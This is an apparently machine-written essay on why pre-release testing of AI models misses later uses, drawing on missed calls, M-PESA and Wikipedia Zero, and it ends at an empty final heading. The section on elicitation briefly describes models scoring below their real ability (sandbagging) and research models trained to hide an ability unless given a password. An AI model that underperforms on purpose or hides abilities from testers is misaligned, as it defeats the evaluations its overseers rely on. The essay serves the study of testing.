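# What users with few resources show about the limits of testing AI models before release

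## What testing before release can and cannot show

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply. Its developer trains it on huge amounts of writing, then trains it further to follow instructions and to refuse certain requests. Because the developer does not program the model's abilities one by one, nobody can tell what it will be able to do without testing it. Most large developers now run such tests before they release a model. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) consider this practice valuable in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, but they add that most of these tests take place in controlled conditions that leave out much of real use.

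Users keep trying things after testers stop. People with little money or poor network connections have repeatedly found uses for phones and websites that the designers had not planned. Something similar may happen with AI models, and the right fix would depend on why it happened.

### Capability tests and red teams

A capability test measures what a model can do. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* describes a common quick version, in which researchers put hundreds of questions to the model and a program scores the answers. Other tests require the model to act. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, is a collection of simple puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the model has to explore each game, work out the rules and the goal from what its moves do, and carry out a plan. The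 score compares the number of moves the model needs with the number people need.

Such scores can be too high or too low. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the research on general-purpose AI, models can often answer multiple-choice questions correctly by using a shortcut, which inflates their scores. Researchers have also seen models in experiments score below their real ability, which they call sandbagging.

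A red team is a group of people or programs that try to make a system fail or cause harm so that its developer can fix it. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) defines the work as systematic attempts to make a model violate its developer's goal or policy. Much of this work tests refusals. A developer trains a model to turn down requests for help with, say, a weapon, and the red team looks for wordings or situations in which the model complies anyway.

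*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how members of Microsoft's red team play innocent users as well as attackers. In one exercise, they talked to a chatbot at length while playing someone in distress, such as a person who had lost a loved one. In another, they tested an image generator for gender bias. They wrote prompts about office scenes, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They ran each prompt fifty times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

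A capability test measures what a model can do, while a red team looks for what someone can make it do wrong. A fixed set of questions allows a fair comparison between models, but it covers only the harms and skills that its designers already had in mind. A red team can change its approach as it goes and find kinds of harm that no question set covers. However, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes red-teaming as "adversarial rather than population-representative", meaning that a success shows that a failure can happen, but not how many ordinary users will encounter it. The success may not show whether the failure matters, either. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) includes the complaint that exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, before anyone has asked whether a user could do anything with it.

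### Elicitation, and what a failed attempt means

Elicitation is testers' term for getting a model to show what it can do, through better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Suppose an employer tests a bookkeeper by giving her a year of tangled accounts, but an assistant takes away her working notes after every entry. She fails because she has to start her reasoning afresh each time. A second employer lets her keep the notes, and she finishes quickly. Her skill was the same in both tests, but the second employer was better at eliciting it.

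Almost the same thing happened to an AI model in 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done well at other games, scored only 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. The test software discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves from view once the record grew long. When the company's researchers kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped moves with a summary, the same model scored 38.3%.

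OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher number. But ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, also found a large difference when it tested the later GPT-6 Astra both ways. The best score was 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning. ARC Prize sensibly keeps both setups, because the standard one compares all models on equal terms, while the other shows what a model does with the features its maker designed for it. A reader who sees only one of the two scores, without the test conditions, could seriously misjudge the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues more generally that a claim about capability is really a claim about a test configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited that capability.

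The elicitation gap is the difference between what testers got a model to do and what someone later gets it to do. This gap can be wide. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as increasing the computing power used for training five- to twentyfold.

A failed attempt does not show that an ability is absent. A success, such as solving an unfamiliar puzzle, is usually conclusive. A failure might mean that the ability is missing, but it might equally mean that the prompt was poor or the model lacked a tool. It might also be due to chance, because the same model can respond differently to the same input, as Rao and colleagues point out. For *The Elicitation Game*, a 2025 conference paper, researchers trained models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained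 a password. Anyone who tested such a model without the password would record a failure, although the researchers knew the ability was there because they had hidden it. The paper also notes that people have drawn unsuspected abilities out of real models, sometimes long after release.

Developers would like a capability test to give an upper bound on what a model can do, and Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on the scores models will achieve. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) says that developers actually have a lower bound, fixed by the prompts, tools and training budget they happened to use. The two descriptions are compatible. A test result is an upper bound if nobody who uses the model later is better at elicitation than the tester was, which is a large assumption to make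 about people the tester doesn't know.

A model's failure to perform a task in testing is still some evidence that it lacks the ability. A model that fails after months of skilled effort with good tools is less likely to have the ability than one that fails after a single prompt. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues against dismissing clean test results altogether, finding that they can be strong evidence that a common failure is absent but are very weak evidence about a rare one.

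### What a later user may discover

Better elicitation would uncover hidden abilities, but much of what users find after release is something else. It helps to distinguish four kinds of discovery. All the examples below are invented.

A user may discover an ability that testers did not look for. For example, a knitter might paste in a chart, ask why her sleeve comes out crooked, and find that the model can pick out the faulty row, even though no tester had ever shown it a knitting chart.

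Users may also put a familiar ability to a new purpose. The model's ability to shorten writing is well known, but a shopkeeper who pays for each text message uses it to fit the week's order into a single message.

A third user finds a new way around a limit. A pupil whose tutoring service allows ten questions a day puts thirty into one message. That limit is commercial. The refusals that developers train into models for safety are also limits, and people look for ways around them with more at stake.

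Finally, ordinary behaviour may do harm in a new setting. For example, a model may round numbers to make them easier to read. This is fine in a newsletter, but if a nurse uses the model to copy children's medicine doses into a table, the rounding could make the doses wrong.

More elicitation would not have exposed the problem in the nurse's case, because the model did in the clinic what it had done in every test. Bullwinkel and colleagues similarly note that a mistake can do far more damage when a model summarises patient records than when the same model helps with creative writing. Wang and colleagues warn that a safe model can also become dangerous once a developer connects it to tools, such as one that makes payments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study of real medical use in which models with strong test scores still gave unsafe or ambiguous responses across more than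 300,000 interactions.

All four people in these examples put a model to an unplanned use, meaning one its designers did not foresee. Misuse, by contrast, is use that breaks the provider's rules or harms others, with or without bad intent. The knitter and the shopkeeper clearly did not misuse the model. Whether the pupil did depends on the wording of the rules, and the nurse's use becomes misuse if a wrong dose reaches a child. Plenty of misuse is foreseen. For example, developers expect that someone will ask for help with a fraudulent email, and they train the model accordingly.

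### Constrained users

Constrained users are people whose money, bandwidth, device, language, location or permissions limit how they can use a service. They need not be poor. An engineer at a bank that blocks chatbots on office computers is constrained at work but not at home.

Different constraints are likely to have different effects. Paying per message may well encourage people to look for a cheaper method, but also discourage them from experimenting, since each failed experiment costs money. A slow connection makes pictures and long replies slower to load. People who share a phone could ask their questions in one conversation, which the model would then treat as coming from a single person. These are plausible guesses, and only measurement can show whether people behave this way.

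Language affects the model as well as the user. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that safeguards can sometimes fail when a request is in a language that was uncommon in the training data. But when Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a family of small Microsoft models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, refusals carried over surprisingly well, even though the later stage of training had used only English. All three languages have a great deal of written text, so the test does not show how well the result would hold for languages with much less.

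Users of the same underlying model can have different permissions. In September 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards against certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Someone who wants the blocked help but has not passed the vetting has a motive to look for a way around the limit, and a lower price would not remove that motive.

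### Two ways for a test to fall short

Testers may miss a problem that users later find because they sent different kinds of requests or because they sent too few. The population gap consists of the problems missed because testers' requests differ in kind from those of later users. If no tester knits, ten times as many requests from the same testers will probably still include no knitting charts. The scale gap consists of the problems missed because tests contain far fewer requests than real use, even if the requests are of the same kind. A failure that occurs once in a million requests will almost certainly not appear in a test of a few thousand, but it will appear every day in a service that answers a hundred million requests a day.

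Kaur treats these as separate conditions that a test must meet, and shows why a larger sample cannot make up for an unrepresentative one. Even if a model handles every tested request of one kind correctly, it could fail at any rate on another kind, unless there is some reason to think the two are linked. Kaur also compared two public sets of hostile test prompts with 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. The test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries, both in wording and on a measure meant to capture meaning.

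That result is easy to overinterpret because the real queries came from ordinary use, and prompts that imitate attackers ought to look different. It would be fairer to compare the imitations with real attackers' requests, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of such requests.

When a model fails unexpectedly after release, the developer can sometimes tell which gap in testing was responsible by resending the request many times. If the model fails nearly every time, a few such requests would have exposed the problem, so probably no tester thought to send one. If it fails once in a hundred thousand attempts, and testers had already been sending similar requests, they sent too few. Many cases will be a mixture of the two.

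### Four competing answers

Four answers are on offer to the question of why testers miss things and what would help.

1. Testers differ from users. If so, developers should recruit other testers. *Reality Check* (2025) makes the case for inviting members of the public, who may bring up "off-label" uses, or failures in other cultures and languages, that experts would not think of.
2. Testers send too few requests. On this view the testers' backgrounds matter less than the size of the test, and programs that generate requests in bulk should do much of the work.
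3. Past users' conversations can fill the gap. Instead of imagining what people will ask, a developer takes what they have already asked and replays it with the unreleased model, a method known as deployment simulation. Real requests already play a part in safety testing: OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on difficult requests drawn from the use of its products, alongside others from human red teams.
4. Only release reveals some uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states flatly that testing before release cannot anticipate every future failure, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that systems which behave safely in simple, controlled settings can often fail in new and more complex ones. If that is the main problem, developers should put more of their effort into post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring how a system behaves and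 how people use it after release.

More than one of these can be true, and different ones may be true of different discoveries. The third and fourth are the hardest to reconcile. A replay contains only past requests, made to an older model with different abilities and perhaps a different price, so it is useful to the extent that future users behave like past ones.

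## How scarcity led people to unplanned uses of phones and websites

The best-known evidence that users find what designers miss comes from people who worked out cheaper ways to use phones and websites. *Please call ME.N.U.4EVER*, a study by Bidwell, Lalmas and colleagues of phone use in a poor rural part of South Africa, calls designers and developers "naïve" about such inventions. The researchers argue that most technologists work in cities and belong to the fifth of the world's population living on more than $10 a day, so they rarely face the problems these inventions solve. People who test AI models are probably no poorer, so if this explanation is right, it should apply to them too.

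### Missed calls

When mobile phones spread through Africa and Asia, most networks charged the caller the full cost of a call and the recipient nothing. The Los Angeles Times' *Using hang-up calls to send a message* (2007) contrasts this with the United States, where companies split the cost between the two. Unanswered calls were free, and mobile phones kept a list of missed calls, so people could send a signal by letting a friend's phone ring once and hanging up. The friend would see who had called and, with luck, call back and pay for the call.

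Kenyans call a deliberate missed call flashing, Rwandans call it beeping and Sri Lankans call it a ring cut. Jonathan Donner, a researcher at Microsoft Research India, did fieldwork on the practice in Rwanda in 2004. According to a summary by the design researcher Jan Chipchase, Donner distinguished three kinds. With a callback beep, the caller asks the other person to ring back. With an instrumental beep, the caller sends an instruction agreed beforehand, such as "pick me up now". With a relational beep, the caller only lets someone know they are thinking of them.

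A beep contains no words, so the recipient has to work out its meaning from who sent it and when. *Africa calling* (Coyne, 2019) retells Donner's example of a dairy trader whose suppliers beeped him about their milk. A beep meant there was milk if it came from some farmers and no milk if it came from others, and the trader could tell which by the number on the screen. Another man knew that two beeps from his wife late in the evening meant she had finished work and he should pick her up.

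People also developed an etiquette for beeping. In the interviews that Scientific American's *Rules of beeping* reproduces, the main rule is that the richer person pays, so a callback beep goes to someone with more money. Friends of similar means may beep each other when their credit runs out, but nobody should beep too often. Anyone who wants a favour should pay for a proper call, so a man who supplied chickens to hotels never beeped his customers, and a student thought it hopeless to beep a woman he was courting. One employer bought a used handset for each of his refuse collectors and gave them only enough credit to beep him. Rwandans who paid by monthly contract had a special prefix in their phone numbers. The prefix began as a status symbol, but it also identified them as people who could afford to call back, and some started hiding their numbers.

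Studies that Donner cited put such calls at between 20% and more than 30% of all calls in Africa. A marketing chief at Zain, a mobile operator in Sudan, told Reuters that its network carried about 355 million calls a day and another 130 million missed ones, which would make missed calls about 27% of the total. LIRNEasia, a Sri Lankan telecommunications think tank, reprinted the Reuters story. Some missed calls are not deliberate signals, so in The Irish Times' *After the beep* Donner describes them only as potential beeps.

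The operators had to carry this traffic but could not bill for it, so several offered an official substitute. Zain planned a "call me back" message sent over a cheaper part of its network. Safaricom, Kenya's largest operator, allowed five such requests a day, with the advice "Stop Flashing! Ask Nicely".

In South Africa, the mobile operator MTN let people send free call-back requests with ten characters to identify themselves. Bidwell and colleagues found that villagers used the space for messages instead, such as "IM.SICK", "NO.AIRTIME" and "@HOME". Only 28% of the texts that 16 interviewees showed them were names or nicknames. Users could send five requests a day but change the text only once, so young people sometimes sent their mothers a request with a message meant for a lover, knowing that their mothers would look only at the number.

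Companies eventually adopted this unplanned use of the missed call and designed services around it. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online journal, describes how customers of India's largest bank can ring a number, hang up and receive their balance by text. The consumer-goods company Hindustan Unilever built an entertainment channel on the same principle and gained around 50 million subscribers.

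### From phone credit to M-PESA

Prepaid phone credit also acquired a second use. A worker in the city could buy credit and transfer it to someone at home, who might use it, pass it on or sell it for cash. *Only Indians make, receive missed calls* (2009) describes a migrant worker who transferred credit to his family's grocer, and the grocer passed the value on to them. (The title is wrong about missed calls, which LIRNEasia found in every country it studied.)

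Phone credit lost value when people used it as money. NextBillion's *Airtime as Remittance* calculates that with a 10% sales tax, someone who paid $5 might receive $4.54 in credit. The price also included the phone company's margin, and whoever turned the credit back into cash took a commission. People used it anyway, which suggests that the alternatives were worse. *M-PESA* (Hughes and Lonie, 2007) describes Kenyans sending cash home in disguised parcels on buses, in a country where highway robbery was common. Formal transfer companies were expensive and had few offices in rural areas.

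BBC's *Money via mobile* reports that the UK's Department for International Development had noticed African customers using airtime "as a sort of quasi-currency". The department also paid for *Innovative Demand Models for Telecommunications Services* (McKemey, Scott and colleagues, 2003), which studied how poor communities in Botswana, Uganda and Ghana used phones. When Nick Hughes of the phone company Vodafone applied to the department for money to develop a financial service, it gave him nearly £1 million, which Vodafone matched.

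Hughes and his colleagues designed M-PESA (*pesa* is Swahili for money) for repaying small loans, and it had little to do with sending money home. They chose loans after holding workshops in Nairobi and Dar es Salaam, where they asked banks, lenders, charities, technology firms and regulators what stood in the way of their work. Borrowers from Faulu, a Kenyan microfinance lender, met every week in groups of about twenty and handed their repayments to a treasurer, who carried the cash to a bank with some of the others as bodyguards. With M-PESA, a borrower would instead exchange cash for electronic money at a shop that sold phone credit, then repay the loan by text message.

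The pilot began on 11 October 2005 with eight shops and nearly 500 borrowers, who each received a free phone. Susie Lonie, who ran it, writes that she and her colleagues watched the transactions on their screens and guessed at what was going on until they could no longer stand not knowing and sent researchers to find out.

The borrowers repaid their loans through M-PESA, but they also used it for other things. Some larger businesses kept their money in it overnight because the banks closed before the shops did. Travellers deposited cash before a journey and withdrew it a few hours later when they arrived, so that they had no cash to steal on the way. Traders used it to pay one another. People repaid the loans of colleagues who had not learned to use the phone, and took cash in return. A woman whose husband had been robbed sent him his bus fare. Once Lonie's team added the option of buying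 phone credit, some customers sent credit to relatives in the countryside, and others began reselling it.

Meanwhile, the planned use, loan repayment, was causing problems. Borrowers liked it, but Faulu's clerks were printing out the electronic records and retyping them by hand, and Faulu was worried by falling attendance at the weekly meetings. Before the national launch, Safaricom's commercial team and the developers dropped loan repayment, chose a new purpose, "Send Money Home", and cut the service to three functions: depositing or withdrawing cash, sending money to another person, and buying phone credit. The service opened in March 2007 and gained more than 20,000 customers in its first month. The BBC reported that it had a million after eight months and later about 20 million.

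Hughes and Lonie are describing their own success, so their account calls for some caution. It also includes details that make the users' ingenuity seem a little less remarkable. The pilot's menus already let borrowers send money to other people, so the developers had planned the function and failed to foresee only how people would use it. Lonie also writes that practically every Kenyan she worked with sent money to family in the countryside, so people in her own office already knew about the need.

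### Films on Wikipedia

Wikipedia Zero was a programme of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia. Phone companies in poorer countries agreed not to charge customers for the data they used on Wikipedia and its sister sites. Facebook's Free Basics did the same for Facebook and a narrow selection of other services. Global Voices, an international network of writers and translators, tested versions of the app in several countries and found few sites that dealt with local needs.

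The Angolan operator Unitel joined Wikipedia Zero in 2014. It normally charged $2.50 for 50 megabytes, while the median salary in Angola was $720 a year. Downloading a 700-megabyte film would have cost $35, more than half the median monthly salary. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2020* still described internet access as prohibitively expensive for most Angolans.

Wikipedia also lets almost anyone upload files. In March 2016 Motherboard, Vice magazine's technology site, reported that Angolans were hiding films, music and games on the Portuguese-language Wikipedia, sometimes inside files that looked like pictures or documents. They shared the links in a Facebook group with 2,700 members. Wikipedia and Facebook were both free to use, so the members could swap films without paying for data. The Signpost's *Angolan file sharers cause trouble for Wikipedia Zero* (2016) retold the story for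 Wikipedia's volunteers.

Those volunteers had to find and delete the files. Some got tired of it and blocked whole ranges of internet addresses that Angolans seemed to be using. The blocks also shut out people who were editing Wikipedia normally. One editor lifted a block because an amateur photographer in Angola was contributing pictures "of immense value". Other volunteers proposed letting people with free access read Wikipedia but not edit it or upload anything.

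Unlike the missed calls, most of this file sharing was misuse, because it broke Wikipedia's copyright rules. Motherboard's writer sympathized with the file sharers and argued that they were spreading information, which is what Wikipedia is for. But they harmed volunteers who had never agreed to police shared films, and other Angolans who lost their ability to edit.

### What the cases have in common

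In each case, people had a channel that was free, or at least open to any purpose, and the alternatives were expensive. The gain was worth the effort of finding a workaround and teaching it to others.

The effort a trick takes matters as much as the price. A missed call saves very little, but a couple can agree on a code in a minute and use it every day for years. Hiding a film takes more work, but one person does it once and thousands can watch. Somebody is likely to bother if the savings from all the later uses outweigh the effort of finding and learning the trick. Facebook groups and talkative neighbours are important because they let many people use a trick that one person found.

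M-PESA fits this pattern less neatly because it charged for transfers. In Hughes and Lonie's illustration, a shopkeeper pays 60 shillings to send 7,000, a fee of less than 1%. The alternative was to send a friend on a bus with the cash and risk a robbery. The channel only had to be cheap by comparison and allow payments for any purpose.

The same reasoning explains why designers might overlook a use in plain sight. People in Portugal were as able as Angolans to hide a film on Wikipedia, but, as Motherboard points out, they could simply go to another website. A tester with a fast connection could likewise find the trick if she looked for it, but nothing in her own life gives her a reason to look.

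If cost is the cause, workarounds should be more common where prices are high and should fade when prices fall. Some evidence supports this. *What do users at the BOP want?* (de Silva, 2007), a presentation of LIRNEasia's survey of poorer phone users (BOP stands for "bottom of the pyramid"), links the Philippines' high prices to its larger number of missed calls. Billing methods also matter. If a call costs two rupees a minute and the company rounds up to whole minutes, a ten-second message costs the full two rupees, which makes a missed call an attractive substitute. With per-second billing, the same message costs about a third of a rupee. LIRNEasia's *Will missed calls be made history by per-second billing* (2008) raised the possibility that cheap calls would end the practice.

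Missed calls did not disappear quickly when calling became cheap. India had some of the lowest call prices in the world, yet years later Knowledge at Wharton found missed calls thriving there. Anurag Banerjee, whose company ran missed-call campaigns for advertisers, thought the reason was cultural as well as financial. The head of a similar company in Pakistan thought it was mostly cost. Both men had a business to promote, so their opinions are weak evidence. But Coyne's driver in Nairobi was still getting flash calls in 2019, and a habit that began as a way to save money can probably outlast the need for it.

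### Richer people did it too

LIRNEasia's survey of more than 8,600 people in India, Pakistan, the Philippines, Sri Lanka and Thailand casts more doubt on the idea that hardship drives people to find such uses. *Teleuse@BOP* (Samarajiva, 2007) reports that between 43% and 67% of mobile owners used missed calls, depending on the country. (A report by the news agency AFP, published in Business Recorder as *Sri Lanka's mobile missed calls boost communication, cut telecoms revenue*, gives somewhat lower figures, from 36% in India to 65% in the Philippines.) In all five countries, phone owners from the middle and upper social classes used missed calls about as much as poorer owners did.

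The comparison has weaknesses. Samarajiva describes the richer group, about 2,400 people, as a small sample that, unlike the poorer group, did not represent its class. The "middle and upper" group also includes many people who would watch their phone credit. The survey could easily have missed a modest difference between rich and poor, but a large one should have shown up in at least one of the five countries.

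LIRNEasia suggested that people might also hang up to avoid disturbing someone or to give a new acquaintance their number. Donner had heard that the head of India's association of mobile operators exchanged prearranged missed calls with the chairman of a large telecommunications company when they did not want to interrupt each other. Both men could afford a phone call, and they led the industry that was supposedly unaware of the practice.

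The survey measured who used missed calls, so it can't show who invented them. The practice may have started among people who needed to save money and then spread to people who found it convenient. The claim about discovery could then still be true even if a survey taken years later found the practice everywhere, but there is little evidence that it spread this way. Donner traced the practice back to landlines, and Coyne recalls that children away from home used to ring their parents and hang up. Being short of money at a payphone is a constraint that many well-off people have also experienced.

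People who are not poor can also find a use like this when the ordinary way of doing something involves more expense, time or embarrassment than it is worth to them at that moment. Poverty makes such moments far more common, and probably makes people more persistent. But poor users are not so different that nobody else could imagine the uses they invent.

Severe hardship may prevent people from finding unplanned uses. In 2005 LIRNEasia surveyed 3,199 people in India and Sri Lanka with incomes below $100 a month, expecting to learn how they saved money on calls. Ayesha Zainudeen, one of the researchers, told APC, a network of organisations that work on internet access, that people "were not very strategic in their use". More than two-thirds did not use cheaper off-peak rates. Zainudeen thought this was partly because many of them did not own a phone. Someone who borrows a neighbour's phone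 cannot choose when to call or spend long experimenting. The later survey found that missed calls were widespread among phone owners. The most inventive users may therefore be people who have enough access to experiment but too little money to ignore the cost. Studies of how poor people use chatbots could show whether the same is true there.

### How few users it took

M-PESA's pilot also suggests that designers can learn some of what people will do before a mass release. In the year and a half before launch, the designers saw a group of fewer than 500 borrowers use the service to keep money safe overnight, deposit cash when travelling and make payments between traders.

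A trial with hundreds of people is enough to reveal a fairly common use. If one customer in fifty would use a service in a particular way, a trial with 500 customers is almost certain to include at least one of them. If only one in ten thousand would, the chance is about 5%. The uses that Lonie saw must have been relatively common, so they are better evidence of the population gap than of the scale gap. To find them, the developers needed to test with a fairly small number of people from a different population.

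Having the right users may well matter more than having many, but the pilot also differed from the earlier workshops in other ways. At the workshops, representatives of institutions were asked to talk, whereas people in the pilot received phones and real money and were left alone for months while every transaction was recorded. Nairobi bankers might also have discovered that M-PESA could serve as an overnight safe if they had used it for that long. The borrowers all lacked a convenient bank, but they weren't especially needy by local standards. They ran small businesses, perhaps half already had a phone, and Faulu had picked the groups it thought most likely to cope with the technology.

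The pilot did not catch everything, either. CGAP, an organisation that promotes access to finance, was still reporting "unexpected consequences" when M-PESA had nearly 7 million customers. The BBC reports that drivers in Kenya found that police officers who stopped them would not take a bribe through M-PESA, because the payment would be linked to a phone number and could serve as evidence. Drivers could discover this only if they and the police officers both had accounts, which was unlikely in a trial with a few hundred borrowers.

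### Would a test have found these uses?

People remember these three cases because something came of them. Few people record the codes that a couple forgot or the payment trick that never left one village. Even transfers of phone credit, which in hindsight look like an obvious forerunner of mobile money, were rare. Samarajiva's figures show that only 0.3% to 3.8% of mobile owners in the five Asian countries made them. M-PESA itself failed to catch on in India, Romania and Albania, where the operators closed it. The popular story of game players who improved the arithmetic of the language model GPT-3 calls for the same caution.

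A collection of successes shows that users sometimes find what designers missed. Finding out how often this happens, and whether poor users do it more often than rich ones, would require counting both successes and failures in each group. LIRNEasia's survey is the closest to such a comparison, and it found little difference between the groups.

A more basic problem with using these cases against red teams is that none of the accounts describes anyone who looked for unplanned uses before launch and found none. Mobile operators charged for answered calls and dealt with missed calls when their networks filled up. Hughes and his colleagues asked institutions about their difficulties, which is a sensible way to design a product but not a way to discover what people might do with it. The head of Wikipedia Zero told Motherboard that the Wikimedia Foundation had known about the file sharing since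 at least the summer of 2015, and the foundation discussed technical solutions that autumn. Angolans had had free access since the previous year.

Late in the M-PESA pilot, Lonie's team hired electronic-banking consultants to audit the system, the closest that any of the three cases came to using a red team. Their recommendations included a major change to the menus on the shops' phones. During the pilot, several assistants in a shop shared one phone and one "not-so-secret" PIN, and the new design gave each assistant a separate identity. The consultants were useful, but they came in after the shop assistants had spent months showing how they really worked.

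A team that looked earlier might have predicted these uses fairly well. Callers had been hanging up on purpose since the days of landlines, and British officials had already seen people use phone credit as money. Wikipedia's editors knew that people uploaded pirated material, so a team could easily have asked what would happen when uploads became free in a country where data was so expensive. But these clues are easier to recognize afterwards, when the misleading ones have been forgotten. A fair test would have a team list the uses it expected before a service opened, then compare the list with what people did.

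## What poor and poorly connected people do with chatbots

Something close to that comparison took place in rural Rwanda. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people in extreme poverty about $1,000 to spend as they choose, also offered some recipients a WhatsApp chatbot that ran on ChatGPT and could be asked about anything. According to GiveDirectly's *The robots work at night* (2026), its staff had three main uses in mind: planning how to spend the money, thinking through business ideas and getting answers about the programme.

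People did use it in those ways, but they quickly moved on to other questions. One person asked why their child coughed at night, and another asked about conflicts with their spouse. Someone asked how many neighbours to be wary of, and someone else asked the chatbot, "Who are you that you answer me?"

Between November 2025 and April 2026, 832 recipients sent 21,169 messages, or about 25 each. That total includes voice notes, photos and taps on menu buttons, so the number of questions was lower. GiveDirectly gives examples of the unexpected questions but doesn't count them, so they could be a tenth of the messages or most of them. It also published its expectations only alongside the results, which weakens the comparison between the two.

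GiveDirectly didn't find the questions very surprising, since people everywhere ask chatbots about family, health and money. A use that the organisation offering a chatbot didn't plan for may still be familiar to the company that trained the model. OpenAI already had a category for health questions when it sorted ChatGPT conversations by topic, so a question about a coughing child is unlikely to have surprised it. The Rwandan messages therefore show that the charity's plans were too narrow, which is a weaker finding than a gap in a developer's tests would be.

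To prepare for the worst cases, the charity's staff also tried out difficult questions before launch. If someone mentions self-harm or abuse, the chatbot tells them to phone a call centre and alerts the people who work there. The staff could set up this response without foreseeing each question.

### What people ask in four countries

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), a larger study, shows how common some of these uses are. It collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, recruited through Clickworker, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Each participant downloaded their complete ChatGPT history, some going back to December 2022, and uploaded it after a program on their own computer had removed names and contact details.

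The researchers first had an AI model sort the conversations by topic into 24 categories that OpenAI uses in its own reports. They then grouped the conversations again without preset categories. A program turned the opening of each conversation into a list of numbers, so that conversations about similar things had similar numbers. The program then split each country's conversations into 500 small groups and merged the most similar ones until between 36 and 53 remained. AI models drafted and checked a label for each group, and the researchers reviewed the labels.

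Health and wellness was the most common topic in India (8.0% of conversations) and Brazil (9.2%). In Pakistan the most common use was translation between Urdu and English (7.2%), and in Nigeria current affairs came second (7.0%). Advice on earning money online made up 5.7% of conversations in India and 5.9% in Pakistan. Religious questions were prominent only in Nigeria and Pakistan, and conversations about feelings and self-reflection only in Brazil.

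OpenAI's broad headings obscured much of this. "Practical guidance", for example, covers questions about both symptoms and religious practice. The fixed list of 24 categories was more informative. It has separate categories for health and translation, and Pakistan already ranked first for translation. Its clearest omissions were religion and online earning.

The choice of users can distort estimates of chatbot use even more than the choice of categories. WildChat is a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from people who got free access through a research website and agreed to share their chats. Researchers often use it to study how people use chatbots in general. In an earlier draft of their study, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella sorted WildChat and their own data into the same categories. Programming made up 34.4% of Indian conversations in WildChat but only 7.6% in their own data. In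 Brazil the figures were 17.3% and 2.4%. A team that based its tests on WildChat would therefore give programming four to seven times the share it had among the study's participants.

The crowdworkers are not representative either. Many are students, and few have office jobs. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) classes about 35% of Indian messages as work, while Roy Chowdhury and Garimella class 18.5% of their Indian participants' conversations that way. OpenAI counts messages rather than conversations, which may explain part of the difference. OpenAI also found that Indians ask about coding nearly three times as often as the global median. The crowdworkers' conversations may therefore include too little programming to represent India, although WildChat probably includes too much.

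More importantly, recruiting through a crowdwork site leaves out the poorest people. Every participant could get online, complete paid tasks and export a data file, so the study missed people who borrow a phone or know AI only through WhatsApp. It recorded age and gender but not income. Price still limited the people it did reach, since all but one of the 243 Nigerians and all but three of the 206 Pakistanis used the free version.

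National averages have the same problem. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that users of the chatbot Claude in countries with little AI use are more likely to use it for programming. It thinks this is because the first people to use AI in poor countries are wealthy. It suggests that AI companies publish separate figures for users with cheap phones, users who write in local languages and users in remote areas.

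### Answers that use less data than a web page

*Could AI Leapfrog the Web?* (Björkegren, Choi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to studying people for whom data is a serious expense. It analysed 40,350 questions that 469 teachers in Sierra Leone sent to a WhatsApp chatbot over 17 months. The researchers then searched the local version of Google for a sample of the same questions, using a browser that imitated a cheap phone, and measured how much data each result used.

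The average web page took 2,499 kilobytes to load, about 3,100 times as much data as the average AI answer, which took 0.80. At Sierra Leonean prices, loading a thousand web pages cost $2.41. A thousand AI answers cost $30.70 in early 2022, including the computing, but $0.30 in 2024.

Nearly all of that 30 cents pays for computing. Going by the study's figures, the mobile data for a thousand answers costs less than a tenth of a cent. If an organisation covers the computing, as in this project, a teacher pays almost nothing to ask a question. People in Africa and Asia have found new uses for similarly cheap channels, such as using missed calls as signals.

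The teachers had little opportunity to do the same. The organisation that pays for a chatbot can also decide what it is for, and theirs answered only questions about education, partly to save money. Teachers also received training and a brochure of suggested uses. About 69% of their conversations asked for facts or explanations, and 11% were about planning lessons or assessing pupils. A few requests had less to do with teaching. The Center for Global Development mentions teachers who wanted help with reports for insurance claims or with difficult situations involving supervisors.

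The teachers didn't experiment much, even though answers were cheap. The median teacher asked about three questions a month, and by the seventeenth month only about a quarter of the teachers were still active. For 74% of the questions, one of Google's first five results contained most of the main ideas in the AI's answer, so the teachers were mostly using the AI as a cheaper way to get information that was already on the web.

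Phone companies' prices can also determine which chatbot people use. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026), a study of AI for menstrual health, describes discounted "social packages" that cover apps such as WhatsApp and Snapchat but not Google or the rest of the web. Participants who used Snapchat knew its built-in chatbot well and asked it about homework, recipes and television dramas. Almost none had downloaded a separate AI app. Free access drew Angolans to Wikipedia in a similar way, but the Snapchat users were using the chatbot for its intended purpose of answering everyday questions.

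### AI by text message

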